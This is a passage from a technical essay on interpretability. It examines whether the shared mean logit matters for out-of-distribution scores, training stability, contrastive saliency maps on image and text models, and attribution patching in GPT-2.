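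A logit difference discards this information about brightness and sharpness. The loss doesn't matter for explaining why a network chose one class over another, because the mean logit has no effect on that choice.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another test of the information in raw logits is whether they help detect inputs unlike the training data, such as a house number given to a network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles. A simple familiarity score is the highest class probability. Liu and colleagues instead propose the log-sum-exp of the logits, whose negative they call the energy. For a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, they set a threshold for each score that accepted 95% of familiar images. Using the highest probability, they also accepted 51.0% of unfamiliar images on average, compared with 33.0% using the log-sum-exp.

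The improvement could come from either term of the log-sum-exp, so it may be weaker evidence for the density interpretation than it appears to be. The confidence term depends on every class, but the highest probability does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

In Liu and colleagues' example, the highest probability was 1.0 for a familiar image and 0.99 for an unfamiliar one, while the log-sum-exp was 11.19 and 7.11. It is hard to tell whether the difference in log-sum-exp comes from the mean logit or from the class probabilities. The mean logit could be zero for both images if, for instance, one had a logit of 11.19 and nine of −1.24, and the other had logits of 7.1 and 2.5 and eight of −1.2. The difference in log-sum-exp would then come entirely from the small probabilities of the other classes.

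A fairer test compares scores with and without the mean logit. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this. Its score, LogitGap, is the average difference between the highest logit and the others. When computed over all classes, LogitGap is the mean contrast for the predicted class. Most of the paper's experiments use only the top 20% of logits, but both versions are shift-invariant, so they depend only on the posterior.

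The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that each score wrongly accepted as familiar, followed by the AUROC. The AUROC is the chance, as a percentage, that a familiar image scores higher than an unfamiliar one. CLIP is a model that matches images with captions.

| Score | Depends on the mean logit | CIFAR-10, WideResNet, Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, Liang and colleagues | ImageNet, CLIP, Liang and colleagues |
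|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | No | 51.0 / 90.9 | 37.2 / 89.8 | 78.8 / 77.2 |
| Highest logit | Yes | – | 48.2 / 89.9 | 77.5 / 77.0 |
| Log-sum-exp | Yes | 33.0 / 91.9 | 48.3 / 90.0 | 81.6 / 74.8 |
| LogitGap | No | – | 34.9 / 90.6 | 75.2 / 79.2 |

In both of Liang and colleagues' experiments, the best of these scores was the one that ignored the mean logit. The log-sum-exp let through more unfamiliar images than the highest probability did, the reverse of Liu and colleagues' result. The networks and the sets of unfamiliar images were different, so the two studies don't contradict each other, but the advantage of the log-sum-exp is evidently not general. (The highest logit and the log-sum-exp perform almost identically on CIFAR-10 because they are almost the same number. With ten classes they can differ by at most log 10, or 2.3, and they differ by very little when the network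 is confident.)

LogitGap discards the absolute size of the logits, just as the softmax does, although Liang and colleagues justify LogitGap by pointing to this loss in the softmax. Its advantage over the highest softmax probability must therefore come from summarising the same posterior better. They also observe that familiar and unfamiliar images often have similar mean logits, which suggests that the absolute size held little information for telling them apart.

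### Networks trained as density models

Grathwohl and colleagues trained the log-sum-exp directly by adding a second objective to ordinary classifier training. At each training step, they generated artificial images by starting from noise, or from earlier artificial images, and taking 20 noisy steps in the direction that raises the log-sum-exp. They then adjusted the weights to raise it on real images and lower it on the artificial ones. Unlike cross-entropy, this second objective depends on the mean logit.

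The resulting network was 92.9% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.6% for the same architecture with ordinary training, and it could generate images. But training often diverged, and Grathwohl and colleagues had to restart it with lower learning rates or stronger regularisation.

Even in this network, the density was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the posterior was. Over four test sets, the AUROC was 65–75% for the log-sum-exp and 75–89% for the highest posterior probability. One reason may be that density is a poor measure of familiarity for images. Glow, a model designed to estimate densities, was trained on CIFAR-10 and almost always gave images of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images (an AUROC of 5%). How well a network detects unfamiliar images is therefore weak evidence of whether it has learned the density.

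Liu and colleagues instead fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 network so that its log-sum-exp was high for its training images and low for a large collection of other images. The share of unfamiliar images that the network mistook for familiar ones fell to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for a rival method that used the same kind of extra images to train the probabilities. The mean logit may well have helped here, because the training rewarded differences in it between familiar and unfamiliar images. But fine-tuning could also have improved the posterior.

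The density can be computed from an output separate from the classifier's logits, in which case subtracting logits wouldn't discard anything from the trained density. *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models* (2021) compares this design for text classifiers with one that computes the density from the logits.

### Language models and the softmax normaliser

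In language models the mean logit is mostly a nuisance, because large logits cause rounding errors. In an example that Stollenwerk and colleagues take from earlier work, one token has a logit of 128.5 and ten others have logits of 128, so the first token should have a probability of 0.142. If low-precision arithmetic rounds 128.5 to 128, its probability becomes 0.091. Logits of 0.5 and 0 would give the correct probabilities without this rounding error.

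The usual remedy is the z-loss mentioned earlier, which the developers of Google's PaLM popularised. The penalty is

$$\lambda \Big(\log \sum_j \exp f_j\Big)^2, \qquad \lambda = 10^{-4}$$

If the log-sum-exp is 10, the penalty is only 0.01, and its slope with respect to a uniform shift of the logits is 0.002. But the slope of the cross-entropy in that direction is exactly zero, as *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* points out, so the cross-entropy does not counteract even a small penalty.

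If the z-loss worked perfectly, the log-sum-exp would be zero for every text, each logit would equal its token's log-probability, and the implicit density would be the same everywhere. The gradient of a single logit would then have no shared component, but it would vanish for confident predictions, as the gradient of a log-probability does.

A newer remedy, μ-centering, subtracts the mean output embedding from every output embedding after each training step. The mean logit is the dot product of the mean embedding and the hidden state, so it stays at zero however large the hidden state becomes, as *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) explains. The log-sum-exp can still vary, but only when the posterior changes.

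Stollenwerk and colleagues measured how much the test loss rises, on average, when the learning rate isn't ideal. For their largest model with separate input and output embeddings, the average increase was 0.412 with no remedy, 0.253 with weight decay, 0.109 with the z-loss and 0.061 with μ-centering. So keeping the mean logit at zero made training more stable.

Some recent work nevertheless treats the size of raw logits as a sign of how certain a language model is. *Semantic Energy* (2025) replaces an entropy-based measure of uncertainty with one based on logits to detect false statements. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) ranks scientific hypotheses using raw logits alongside log-probabilities, arguing that normalising over the whole vocabulary can distort the signal.

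A token's raw logit is its log-probability plus the log-sum-exp, so any improvement over the log-probability must come from the log-sum-exp. The log-sum-exp includes a confidence term, which depends on the probabilities of all the other tokens. To test whether the mean logit helps, one could subtract it from every logit and recalculate the score. If the new score worked equally well, everything useful in the original score would have been in the posterior.

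*Semantic Energy* concedes that logits resemble energies only because of how developers initialise and regularise networks. It attributes this to cross-entropy being unchanged when the logits are rescaled, but cross-entropy is unchanged only when the same constant is added to every logit. Doubling the logits (2, 1, 0), for example, raises the first probability from 0.665 to 0.867. Because the resemblance depends on training choices, scores based on raw logits may not be comparable between models. A model trained with a strong z-loss could have raw logits close to its log-probabilities, while another model with the same predictions could have much larger ones.

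Language models also differ from image classifiers in that they already assign a probability to their input. By the chain rule, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

$$\log p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \log p(x_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

A prompt's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, leaving out the first token if the model doesn't predict it. Training maximises these terms directly. The sum doesn't include the log-sum-exp of the logits at the last position. For example, if the tokens of a three-token prompt have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, the prompt has a probability of 0.01. Adding 7 to every logit at the last position would multiply the prompt's implicit density by about 1,100 but leave its probability at 0.01.

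## Tests of contrastive saliency on images and text

Replacing a single logit with a logit difference both removes the shared component and introduces a foil, whose evidence counts against the class being explained. If the new heatmap is better, either change could be the reason.

Mean contrast helps to separate the effect of removing the shared component from the effect of choosing a particular foil. It removes the shared component but spreads the comparison over all the other classes, so no single class has much influence. If mean contrast does as well as the difference from a close foil, the shared component was the problem. If it does no better than the raw logit, the benefit comes from the choice of foil.

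### Changing pixels along the gradient

Wang and Wang made this comparison on nine convolutional networks, using all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. For each image they computed the gradients of the correct class's raw logit and of its mean, maximum and weighted contrasts. They moved every pixel slightly up or down according to the sign of each gradient, then measured the change in the class's logit, its probability and the network's accuracy.

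Weighted contrast increased the probability and the accuracy most. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same pattern. Weighted and maximum contrast raised the probability and the accuracy, while the raw gradient and mean contrast raised the logit. (No pixel moved by more than 0.003, which is less than one shade of grey. Wang and Wang's paper gives a limit of 0.001, but they told Eriksson and colleagues that they had used 0.003.)

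Part of this result was inevitable, because weighted contrast has the same direction as the gradient of the probability. For small steps, following the sign of that gradient is the fastest way to raise the probability. Eriksson and colleagues call the result "very expected".

If the logits are linear, the earlier example with classes A, B and C shows the difference. Moving a distance of 0.5 along the raw gradient of A raises A's logit by 2.7 and its probability from 0.60 to 0.69. Moving the same distance along the weighted contrast raises A's logit by 2.1, but its probability rises to 0.74 because B's logit rises less.

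The result for mean contrast is more informative because it was not guaranteed. Mean contrast contains no shared component, yet it behaved like the raw gradient. If the shared component had stopped the raw gradient from raising the probability, mean contrast should have fixed this. So in these networks the benefit seems to come from comparing the class with its close rivals.

This conclusion assumes that Eriksson and colleagues averaged the gradients of the other classes, and that the sum in their printed formula is a misprint. The assumption seems safe, because a sum of 999 gradients would have outweighed the gradient of the correct class, and the result could hardly have resembled the one for the raw logit.

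### Blurring parts of bird photographs

Both teams also tested larger changes. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, and computed Grad-CAM heatmaps for the two most probable species in each photograph. They then blurred everything except the regions with positive values, or everything except the regions with negative values. They used only photographs in which the second species had a probability above 0.1.

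The table gives Eriksson and colleagues' results as the species' average share of the combined probability of the top two. If a heatmap is good, this share should rise when its positive regions remain and fall when its negative regions remain.

| Species explained | Share before blurring | Positive regions kept, raw logit | Positive regions kept, weighted contrast | Negative regions kept, raw logit | Negative regions kept, weighted contrast |
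|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

For the second species, the raw heatmap hardly distinguishes evidence for the species from evidence against it. Keeping its positive regions raises the share from 0.288 to 0.461, but keeping its negative regions, which should lower the share, also raises it, to 0.402. Blurring destroys evidence, which tends to bring the two species closer to an even split whatever the heatmap shows. The gap between the two resulting shares is 0.06 with the raw logit and 0.56 with weighted contrast.

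Wang and Wang's original numbers are similar. Keeping the positive regions for the second species raised its share from 0.290 to 0.406 with the raw logit and to 0.776 with weighted contrast. They found the same ordering with aircraft, food, flowers and cars, though the raw heatmaps did better there than they had on the species images. On the food photographs, for example, the second class's share rose from 0.286 to 0.669 with the raw logit and to 0.888 with weighted contrast.

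One of their photographs shows a black-footed albatross that the network misclassified as a northern fulmar. When they blurred the regions that raw Grad-CAM identified as evidence against albatross, the probability of albatross fell from 0.221 to below 0.05. When they instead blurred the regions identified using weighted contrast, it rose to 0.835.

This is good evidence that weighted contrast finds what separates two similar species, but it doesn't show why the raw heatmap fails. The share depends only on the difference between the two logits, so anything that raises both equally leaves it unchanged, whether or not the other 198 logits also rise. Mean contrast could have distinguished these two cases, but Wang and Wang's table doesn't include it.

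Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test on photographs without a close rival, where the second species had a probability below 0.1. The most probable species started with a share of 0.985. Keeping its positive regions gave 0.981 with the raw logit and 0.979 with weighted contrast. Keeping the negative regions gave 0.442 and 0.351, respectively, so weighted contrast still had an advantage on these regions, though a smaller one.

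Weighted contrast cancels the shared component in these photographs too. If a large shared component had spoiled the raw heatmaps, they should have failed here as well. But the positive regions of the raw heatmap preserved nearly all of the share, which could not have risen but could have fallen far.

### A test that doesn't favour one target

Measuring success by the probability favours explanations of the probability, and the same would be true of the logit. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) list the choice of output among the things that can distort comparisons of explanation methods, and suggest a way around this problem.

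One test uses a network trained on images with an added trigger, such as a watermark, so that it puts any image with the trigger in a chosen class. A good explanation of that class should highlight the trigger. One measure, trigger recall, is the proportion of the trigger's pixels that are among the heatmap's highest-scoring pixels. It depends only on the location of those pixels, so it does not inherently favor logits or probabilities as the target.

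They also replace the highest-scoring pixels with clean ones and measure the resulting change in a class's logit as a fraction of the change for a fully clean image. This measure does depend on the shared component.

When a trigger makes the network almost certain of one class, no other class scores close to it. Trigger recall is therefore better for testing whether a shared component distorts heatmaps than for comparing foils.

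### Why mean contrast looks like the raw logit

Wang and Wang also compared the heatmaps by eye and found that those from mean contrast looked almost the same as those from raw Grad-CAM. Eriksson and colleagues saw this too. This seems odd at first, because only mean contrast is shift-invariant.

Eriksson and colleagues attribute the similarity to the "tiny scaling factor" in mean contrast, which is 1/199 for 200 species. Wang and Wang also mention this factor, along with the cancellation of positive and negative values among the other classes. But the factor doesn't remove a shared component from the average being subtracted. Suppose every species' heatmap contains a shared value of 3 in some region. The shared values in the other 199 heatmaps add up to 597, and dividing by 199 gives 3, so mean contrast subtracts the whole shared value.

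The factor does shrink the contribution of any single rival. If the runner-up's heatmap has a value of 8 in some region, it contributes only 0.04. This explains why mean contrast doesn't separate the two most probable species, but not why subtracting the average heatmap makes so little visible difference.

The simplest explanation is that the average heatmap is weak, so the shared component is small in these networks. Alternatively, because every species in the data is a bird, the average heatmap may highlight the bird, just as the predicted species' heatmap does. Suppose the predicted species' heatmap has values of 8 on the bird and 0 on the background, and the average heatmap has values of 4 and 0. Mean contrast is then 4 and 0, which looks the same as the raw heatmap after rescaling. In that case, the shared component would be large but would not visibly distort the raw heatmap.

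Eriksson and colleagues collected data that help to choose between these explanations, though they used the data for another purpose. For 1,000 random ImageNet images, they plotted the length of a logit's input gradient against the logit's value. They found that higher logits had longer gradients, and they estimate that the gradient of a dominant class is around three to four times as long as those of the other classes.

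This limits the size of the shared component. The average of several gradients can't be longer than their average length, so the average gradient of the other classes is at most about a quarter to a third as long as the dominant class's gradient. It is probably much shorter, since gradients that point in different directions partly cancel. The estimate is rough and applies to gradients with respect to pixels, whereas the heatmaps that looked alike came from Grad-CAM.

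The training of the bird classifiers also suggests that the shared component is small. A network pretrained on 1,000 classes normally needs a new last layer to classify 200 species. That layer's weights usually start as random numbers centred on zero, so the average of its 200 rows is initially only about $1/\sqrt{200}$, or 7%, as long as a typical row. Eriksson and colleagues trained with stochastic gradient descent and momentum, which changes the average row only through weight decay. The argument isn't conclusive, because backpropagation through the rest of the network to the image could still amplify the average row more than others.

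Measuring the shared component directly would be easy. The gradient of the mean logit takes one backward pass, and its length can be compared with that of the centred logit's gradient:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \nabla \bar f \rVert}{\lVert \nabla f_t - \nabla \bar f \rVert}, \qquad \bar f = \frac{1}{K}\sum_j f_j$$

With a ratio of 0.05, raw and centred heatmaps could hardly differ, while with a ratio of 2, most of a raw heatmap would be irrelevant to the prediction. Comparing heatmaps by eye can't replace this measurement. Eriksson and colleagues couldn't reproduce the appearance of Wang and Wang's heatmaps, which had much smaller negative areas than their own, probably because the two teams displayed them differently.

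### Words that decide between two tokens

A language model has tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, and much of the same evidence supports many of them. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the last word of the prompt. Here, "from" matters because it requires a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model ranked "barking" above other such verbs. When the foil is "crying", "dog" becomes important, and when it is "walking", "stop" does.

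Yin and Neubig (2022) tested three explanation methods on GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion). The first multiplies the gradient by the input, the second takes the length of the gradient for each word, and the third, erasure, removes a word and measures how much the output changes. They applied each method to the predicted token's score alone and to the difference between that score and the score of a foil, an alternative token.

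The test sentences came from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which a one-word difference makes one sentence grammatical and the other ungrammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the foil for "themselves" is "herself", and the word that decides between them is "teenagers". Yin and Neubig marked the deciding word automatically and checked how high each explanation ranked it. An explanation scores 1 for ranking it first, 0.5 for second, 0.33 for third, and so on.

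Averaging their published scores over the eleven sentence types gives the following results.

| Explanation method | GPT-2, token alone | GPT-2, with foil | GPT-Neo, token alone | GPT-Neo, with foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Random scores | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

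The foil helped on average in all six comparisons, but the improvements were small except for erasure on GPT-Neo. Random scores did well because the prompts are short. Without a foil, none of the methods did much better than chance.

With GPT-2, adding a foil improved all three methods on every sentence type in which the deciding word was, on average, at least two words before the prediction. It made them worse only on some sentence types where the deciding word usually came right before the prediction. For example, in "Phillip was lifting this mouse", the deciding word is "this" and the foil is "mice". On such sentences, gradient times input scored 0.98 without a foil and 0.51 with one.

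This high score is mostly luck, because an explanation that nearly always picks the last word is right whenever the last word is the deciding one. If an adjective separates the determiner from the noun, as in "this upset child", the score without a foil drops from 0.98 to about 0.35, while the score with a foil is about 0.45.

GPT-Neo fits this pattern less well. With gradient times input, the foil lowered the score for eight of the eleven sentence types, and the average improved only because two of the others had large gains.

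In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) left out two of the eleven types because Yin and Neubig had missed some of the evidence in them. In sentences like "Most associations buy those libraries", Yin and Neubig counted only the noun "associations" as evidence for the plural verb, but "most" is evidence too. These two types are also among the four on which the foil lowered the gradient methods' scores for GPT-2.

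Ferrando and colleagues always used the logit difference as the target and compared ways of dividing it among the input words. Their own methods add up how much each word's representation contributes to the difference at every layer, and one also tracks how the representations mix from layer to layer. These methods ranked the deciding words higher than gradients or erasure did. In one example, where the choice was between "has" and "have", gradient length, gradient times input and erasure disagreed, and none picked out the subject, "report". A logit difference therefore doesn't guarantee a good explanation, even with the right foil.

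Yin and Neubig compare explanations of a token alone only with explanations of the same token against a foil, so their results can't show whether the gains come from the foil or from removing the shared component. The "barking" example suggests the foil, because the word "from" favours "barking" and "crying" over most of the vocabulary, and centring the logits would leave much of that effect in place. But the shared component may be much larger in a language model than in a bird classifier. In the small models trained with Adam described earlier, the mean output embedding was more than half as long as a typical one. Explaining the centred logit or the log-probability of "barking" would remove this component without a specific foil, so it could play the same role as mean contrast did for images.

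### Predicting what GPT-2 will say

Yin and Neubig also tested whether the explanations help people. They showed ten graduate students in machine learning a prompt and two possible next words, such as "himself" and "herself", and asked which one GPT-2 had given the higher probability. The students made 4,000 judgements, 800 without an explanation and 800 with each of four kinds.

| Explanation shown | Correct predictions | Students called it useful |
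|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38% | – |
| Gradient times input, token alone | 64.00% | 62.12% |
| Gradient times input, with foil | 65.62% | 63.88% |
| Erasure, token alone | 63.12% | 46.50% |
| Erasure, with foil | 64.62% | 64.88% |

The foil improved accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points. Yin and Neubig report this gain as significant, but only just (p = 0.050), in a statistical model that allows for differences between students and between word pairs. If all the judgements were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 points, so chance could easily produce a gain of this size. The students found erasure useful far more often with a foil than without one, but the foil had little effect on how well they predicted the model.

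(The breakdown by whether GPT-2 was right is puzzling. In the plain percentages, the foil helped mainly when GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word. In the statistical model, it helped when GPT-2 had chosen the right one.)

The task also suits contrastive explanations, because the students had to choose between the same two words that the explanation compared, which made the foil relevant by design. The study doesn't show that people would understand predictions better in general, for instance if they had to guess the next word without two options.

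### Text classifiers with a few classes

In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) found that the two kinds of explanation differed much less. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, in three sizes each, to classify short texts. They used LRP, gradient times input and gradient length to explain either the logit of the predicted class or the difference between that logit and another class's.

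On two sets of sentences to classify as positive or negative, explanations of a single RoBERTa logit and of the difference between its two logits had a correlation above 0.99. With two classes there is only one possible foil, and the logits can be written as $m + d$ and $m - d$, where their mean $m$ is the shared component. An explanation of the first logit contains both $m$ and $d$, while an explanation of the difference contains only $2d$. The two can correlate almost perfectly only if $m$ adds very little or has nearly the same pattern as $d$.

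Eberle and colleagues suggest that with only two classes, LRP already accounts for the alternative. That would be true of a network with a single output, but LRP applied to one of two logits starts from that logit alone. A likelier reason is that cross-entropy pushes the two logits in opposite directions by equal amounts at every training step, so most of what the network learns is encoded in $d$.

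With more classes, the correlations depended on the model. The two datasets were biographies of people in five medical occupations and descriptions of animals in eight groups.

| Model | Occupations, five classes | Animals, eight classes |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.88–0.93 | 0.97–0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.70–0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38–0.62 | 0.54–0.79 |

The low correlations for T5 may have to do with its output. RoBERTa and GPT-2 had a new last layer with one logit per class, but T5 generated the class name as text, so its logits covered a whole vocabulary. Much of T5's evidence for the word "nurse" could be evidence that the answer is an occupation, which would equally support "surgeon". A large shared component in the output embeddings could have the same effect. T5 also has a different architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate either cause.

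Eberle and colleagues also had annotators highlight the words in 100 biographies that explained the person's occupation. Some annotators answered why the person was, say, a surgeon, and others why the person was a surgeon rather than a physician. The first group highlighted eight words on average and the second group four. In one surgeon's biography, only the first group highlighted "medical degree", which makes sense because physicians have one too.

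The models' explanations agreed about equally well with both sets of people's highlights, whether or not the explanations used a foil. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the largest difference over all classes was 0.06.

This doesn't contradict Yin and Neubig, because the experiments differ in ways that matter. A classifier with five occupations has fewer shared distinctions to cancel than a language model with a whole vocabulary. The occupations are also fairly easy to tell apart, while "himself" and "herself" differ almost only in the feature being tested. Eberle and colleagues acknowledge that hundreds of closely related classes might give a different result.

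The measures also differ. Yin and Neubig looked for the one word that decides between two tokens. Eberle and colleagues selected as many of the highest-scoring words as people had highlighted and measured the overlap between the two sets, so reordering the selected words had no effect. People also highlight what they consider good evidence, which may not be what the model used. For example, the models often gave high scores to gendered words, which people didn't highlight.

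Eberle and colleagues found that the two kinds of explanation differed more when the model was less certain, especially for RoBERTa. This matches the result on bird photographs, where weighted contrast helped most when another class was almost as likely. It is also consistent with the gradients of different classes sharing only a small component. Subtracting the logit of an unlikely class changes little if that logit has a short gradient, and the gradient couldn't be short if it contained a large component common to all classes.

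### Choosing the foil

The foil determines what the explanation is about, so a poor choice can make the explanation uninformative. For one of Wang and Wang's photographs, the classifier ranked the groove-billed ani first and the shiny cowbird third. The bird's head was evidence for both species, but stronger evidence for the cowbird. Weighted contrast showed this, but maximum contrast could not, because it compared the ani only with the second-ranked species.

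In language models, foils fall into natural groups. Yin and Neubig contrasted common words with each of 10,000 foils, using 500 sentences per word, then grouped the foils whose explanations were similar. For "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and other female pronouns. For "page", a group contained plural nouns such as "tabs", "icons" and "doors". The groups matched grammatical distinctions more closely than word-embedding similarity did.

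This suggests that someone who wants to know how a model decides on gender can use any of several female pronouns as the foil and get a similar answer. But explaining "he" against "she" won't show how the model decided to use a pronoun at all; to explain that choice, the foil must be something other than a pronoun.

A suitable foil can still have little influence if the target is a difference in probabilities. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025), which explains speech-to-text models, notes that this difference is nearly the same as the probability of the predicted token alone when the foil is very unlikely. It therefore uses a score based on the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose that removing part of the recording lowers the predicted word's probability from 0.9 to 0.5 and raises the foil's from 0.001 to 0.002. That part scores 0.400 if the target is the predicted word's probability alone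 and 0.401 if it is the difference in probabilities. The log-odds of the predicted word against the foil fall by 1.28, of which 0.69 comes from the foil.

Some recent methods use the logit difference from the start. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) divides it among concepts extracted from an image classifier rather than among pixels. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) traces a language model's prediction back through its components. It subtracts the vocabulary mean when it explains a single token, but not when it explains a logit difference, where the mean would cancel. Neither target contains the shared component, so running the same method with both would directly separate the foil's effect from that of the shared component.

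When a model makes a mistake, there is often an obvious foil. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) studies errors that language models make on realistic benchmarks, and uses LRP to explain the logit of the wrong token minus that of an alternative. Eriksson and colleagues likewise recommend comparing a wrong prediction with the correct class, even if the network gave the correct class almost no probability.

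With generated text, one also has to choose which part of the output to explain. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) shows that the same method produces different maps for a single token and for a whole generated phrase, and argues that a score can't be interpreted without knowing which of these it explains. For example, a comparison of two French translations could cover only the first word that differs or both complete sentences. A logit difference at the first differing word leaves out everything the model would have written after it.

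## Logit differences in attribution patching of language models

Researchers also use gradients of logit differences to find which internal parts of a language model produce a prediction. They differentiate with respect to the model's activations, the numbers it computes between the prompt and the logits. This has a major advantage over a heatmap of the input, because anyone can check the result by changing the activation and running the rest of the model.

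### Activation patching

Activation patching changes an activation in this way and needs two prompts that differ in one detail. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda uses GPT-2 small. His clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", whose correct continuation is " Mary" (the space is part of the token). In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the correct continuation is " John". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because the missing name is the indirect object of "gave".

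The model first processes the clean prompt, and the researcher stores all its activations. It then processes the corrupted prompt, except that at one chosen place the researcher replaces the activation with the stored one. The rest of the computation continues from there. The score is

$$T = f_{\text{Mary}} - f_{\text{John}}$$

Suppose $T$ is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. If patching in one activation from the clean run raises $T$ from −3 to 0, that activation restores half of the difference between the two prompts.

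GPT-2 has a vector at each token position, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. Nanda patched this whole vector at one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, only patches at the second mention of the giver's name restored the answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last word of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

The choice of prompts already removes much of what the two answers have in common. Both prompts are in English, contain the same two names and should be followed by a name. A component that detects any of this has a similar activation in both runs, so patching it changes little. The logit difference matters for components whose activations differ between the runs.

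Activation patching is slow because every patch needs its own run. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*).

### One backward pass for all patches

Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these patches at once. Let $a$ be any activation, such as the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between token positions). The estimate is

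$$\Delta T \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla_a T$$

with the gradient computed on the corrupted prompt. If a head's output is (1, 0) on the corrupted prompt and (3, 1) on the clean one, and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2), the estimated effect is $2 \times 0.5 - 1 \times 0.2 = 0.8$.

Attribution patching needs one forward pass on each prompt to get the activations, and one backward pass on the corrupted prompt to get the gradients for every activation in the model. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the method takes about as much as four. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each of them at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes. Nanda puts the speed-up at 30,000 times.

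Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the change in an activation between two real prompts, whereas gradient times input multiplies it by the activation itself, which amounts to comparing the activation with zero.

### From the output embeddings back to the residual stream

The backward pass starts from the two rows of the unembedding matrix, which contains the output embeddings. Before GPT-2 computes its logits, it normalises the final residual vector $r$. Apart from subtracting a mean and applying some learned constants, this divides $r$ by its length. The logit of token $i$ is then

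$$f_i = u_i \cdot \frac{r}{|r|} + b_i$$

where the row $u_i$ and the number $b_i$ have absorbed the constants. With $d = u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}$ and $\hat r = r/|r|$, the gradient of the logit difference is

$$\nabla_r T = \frac{1}{|r|}\big(d - (d \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r\big)$$

The second term appears because lengthening $r$ has no effect after normalisation, so the gradient has no component along $r$. Backpropagation then continues through the earlier layers.

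A residual stream with two coordinates can show this. Suppose the rows are (2, 1) for Mary and (1, 2) for John, $b$ is zero, and the final vector is (3, 4) on the corrupted prompt and (4, 3) on the clean one. Both vectors have length 5. Mary's logit is 2.0 on the corrupted prompt and 2.2 on the clean one, while John's is 2.2 and 2.0, so the logit difference rises from −0.2 to 0.2. The gradient on the corrupted prompt is (0.224, −0.168), and multiplying it by the change in the final vector, (1, −1), gives 0.392, close to the true increase of 0.4.

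Adding the vector (10, 0) to every row of the unembedding matrix doesn't change any probability. But patching now raises Mary's logit by 2.2 instead of 0.2, and it raises John's by 1.8 instead of lowering it by 0.2. The difference between the two logits still rises by 0.4, but someone who looked only at the raw logits would think the patch strongly supports both names.

If the added vector were (10, 10), it would raise both logits by 14 in both runs, and the patch would again raise Mary's logit by 0.2. The shared component distorts a patching result only if the patch moves the normalised vector along that component's direction. This may be why Nanda considers the raw logit basically fine for comparing similar prompts, even though it has no absolute scale.

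### Centring the unembedding matrix

The other fix is again to subtract the average row of the unembedding matrix from every row. In the example, adding (10, 0) to every row also adds it to the average row, so subtracting the average removes the change exactly.

TransformerLens, Nanda's library for such experiments, centres logits to a mean of zero by default. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends this because the baseline of the logits is arbitrary. It also notes that using raw logits is unprincipled but tends to work in practice. Some of that experience may come from logits that the library had already centred, in which case it would be weak evidence about uncentred ones.

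Some of the 2026 methods mentioned earlier, such as *Every Component Is a Lookup*, also avoid the raw logit, by centring it or by explaining a difference between logits.

### Components that favour names in general

Centring removes only what all tokens have in common, while a logit difference also removes what the two compared tokens share. A component that raises the logits of all names equally leaves the difference between Mary and John unchanged, but it makes the model more likely to produce a name. The difference therefore omits a real influence on the prediction.

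The next table shows how much four components would change each target. It assumes a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 1,000 of them names. On the corrupted prompt, John has a probability of 0.57 and Mary 0.03. The other names have almost none, and words that aren't names share the remaining 0.40.

| What the component does | Mary's raw logit | Mary's centred logit | Mary's log-probability | Mary − John |
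|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 to every token | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds 2 to every name | 2 | 1.96 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Adds 2 to Mary | 2 | 2.00 | 1.82 | 2 |
| Subtracts 2 from John | 0 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 2 |

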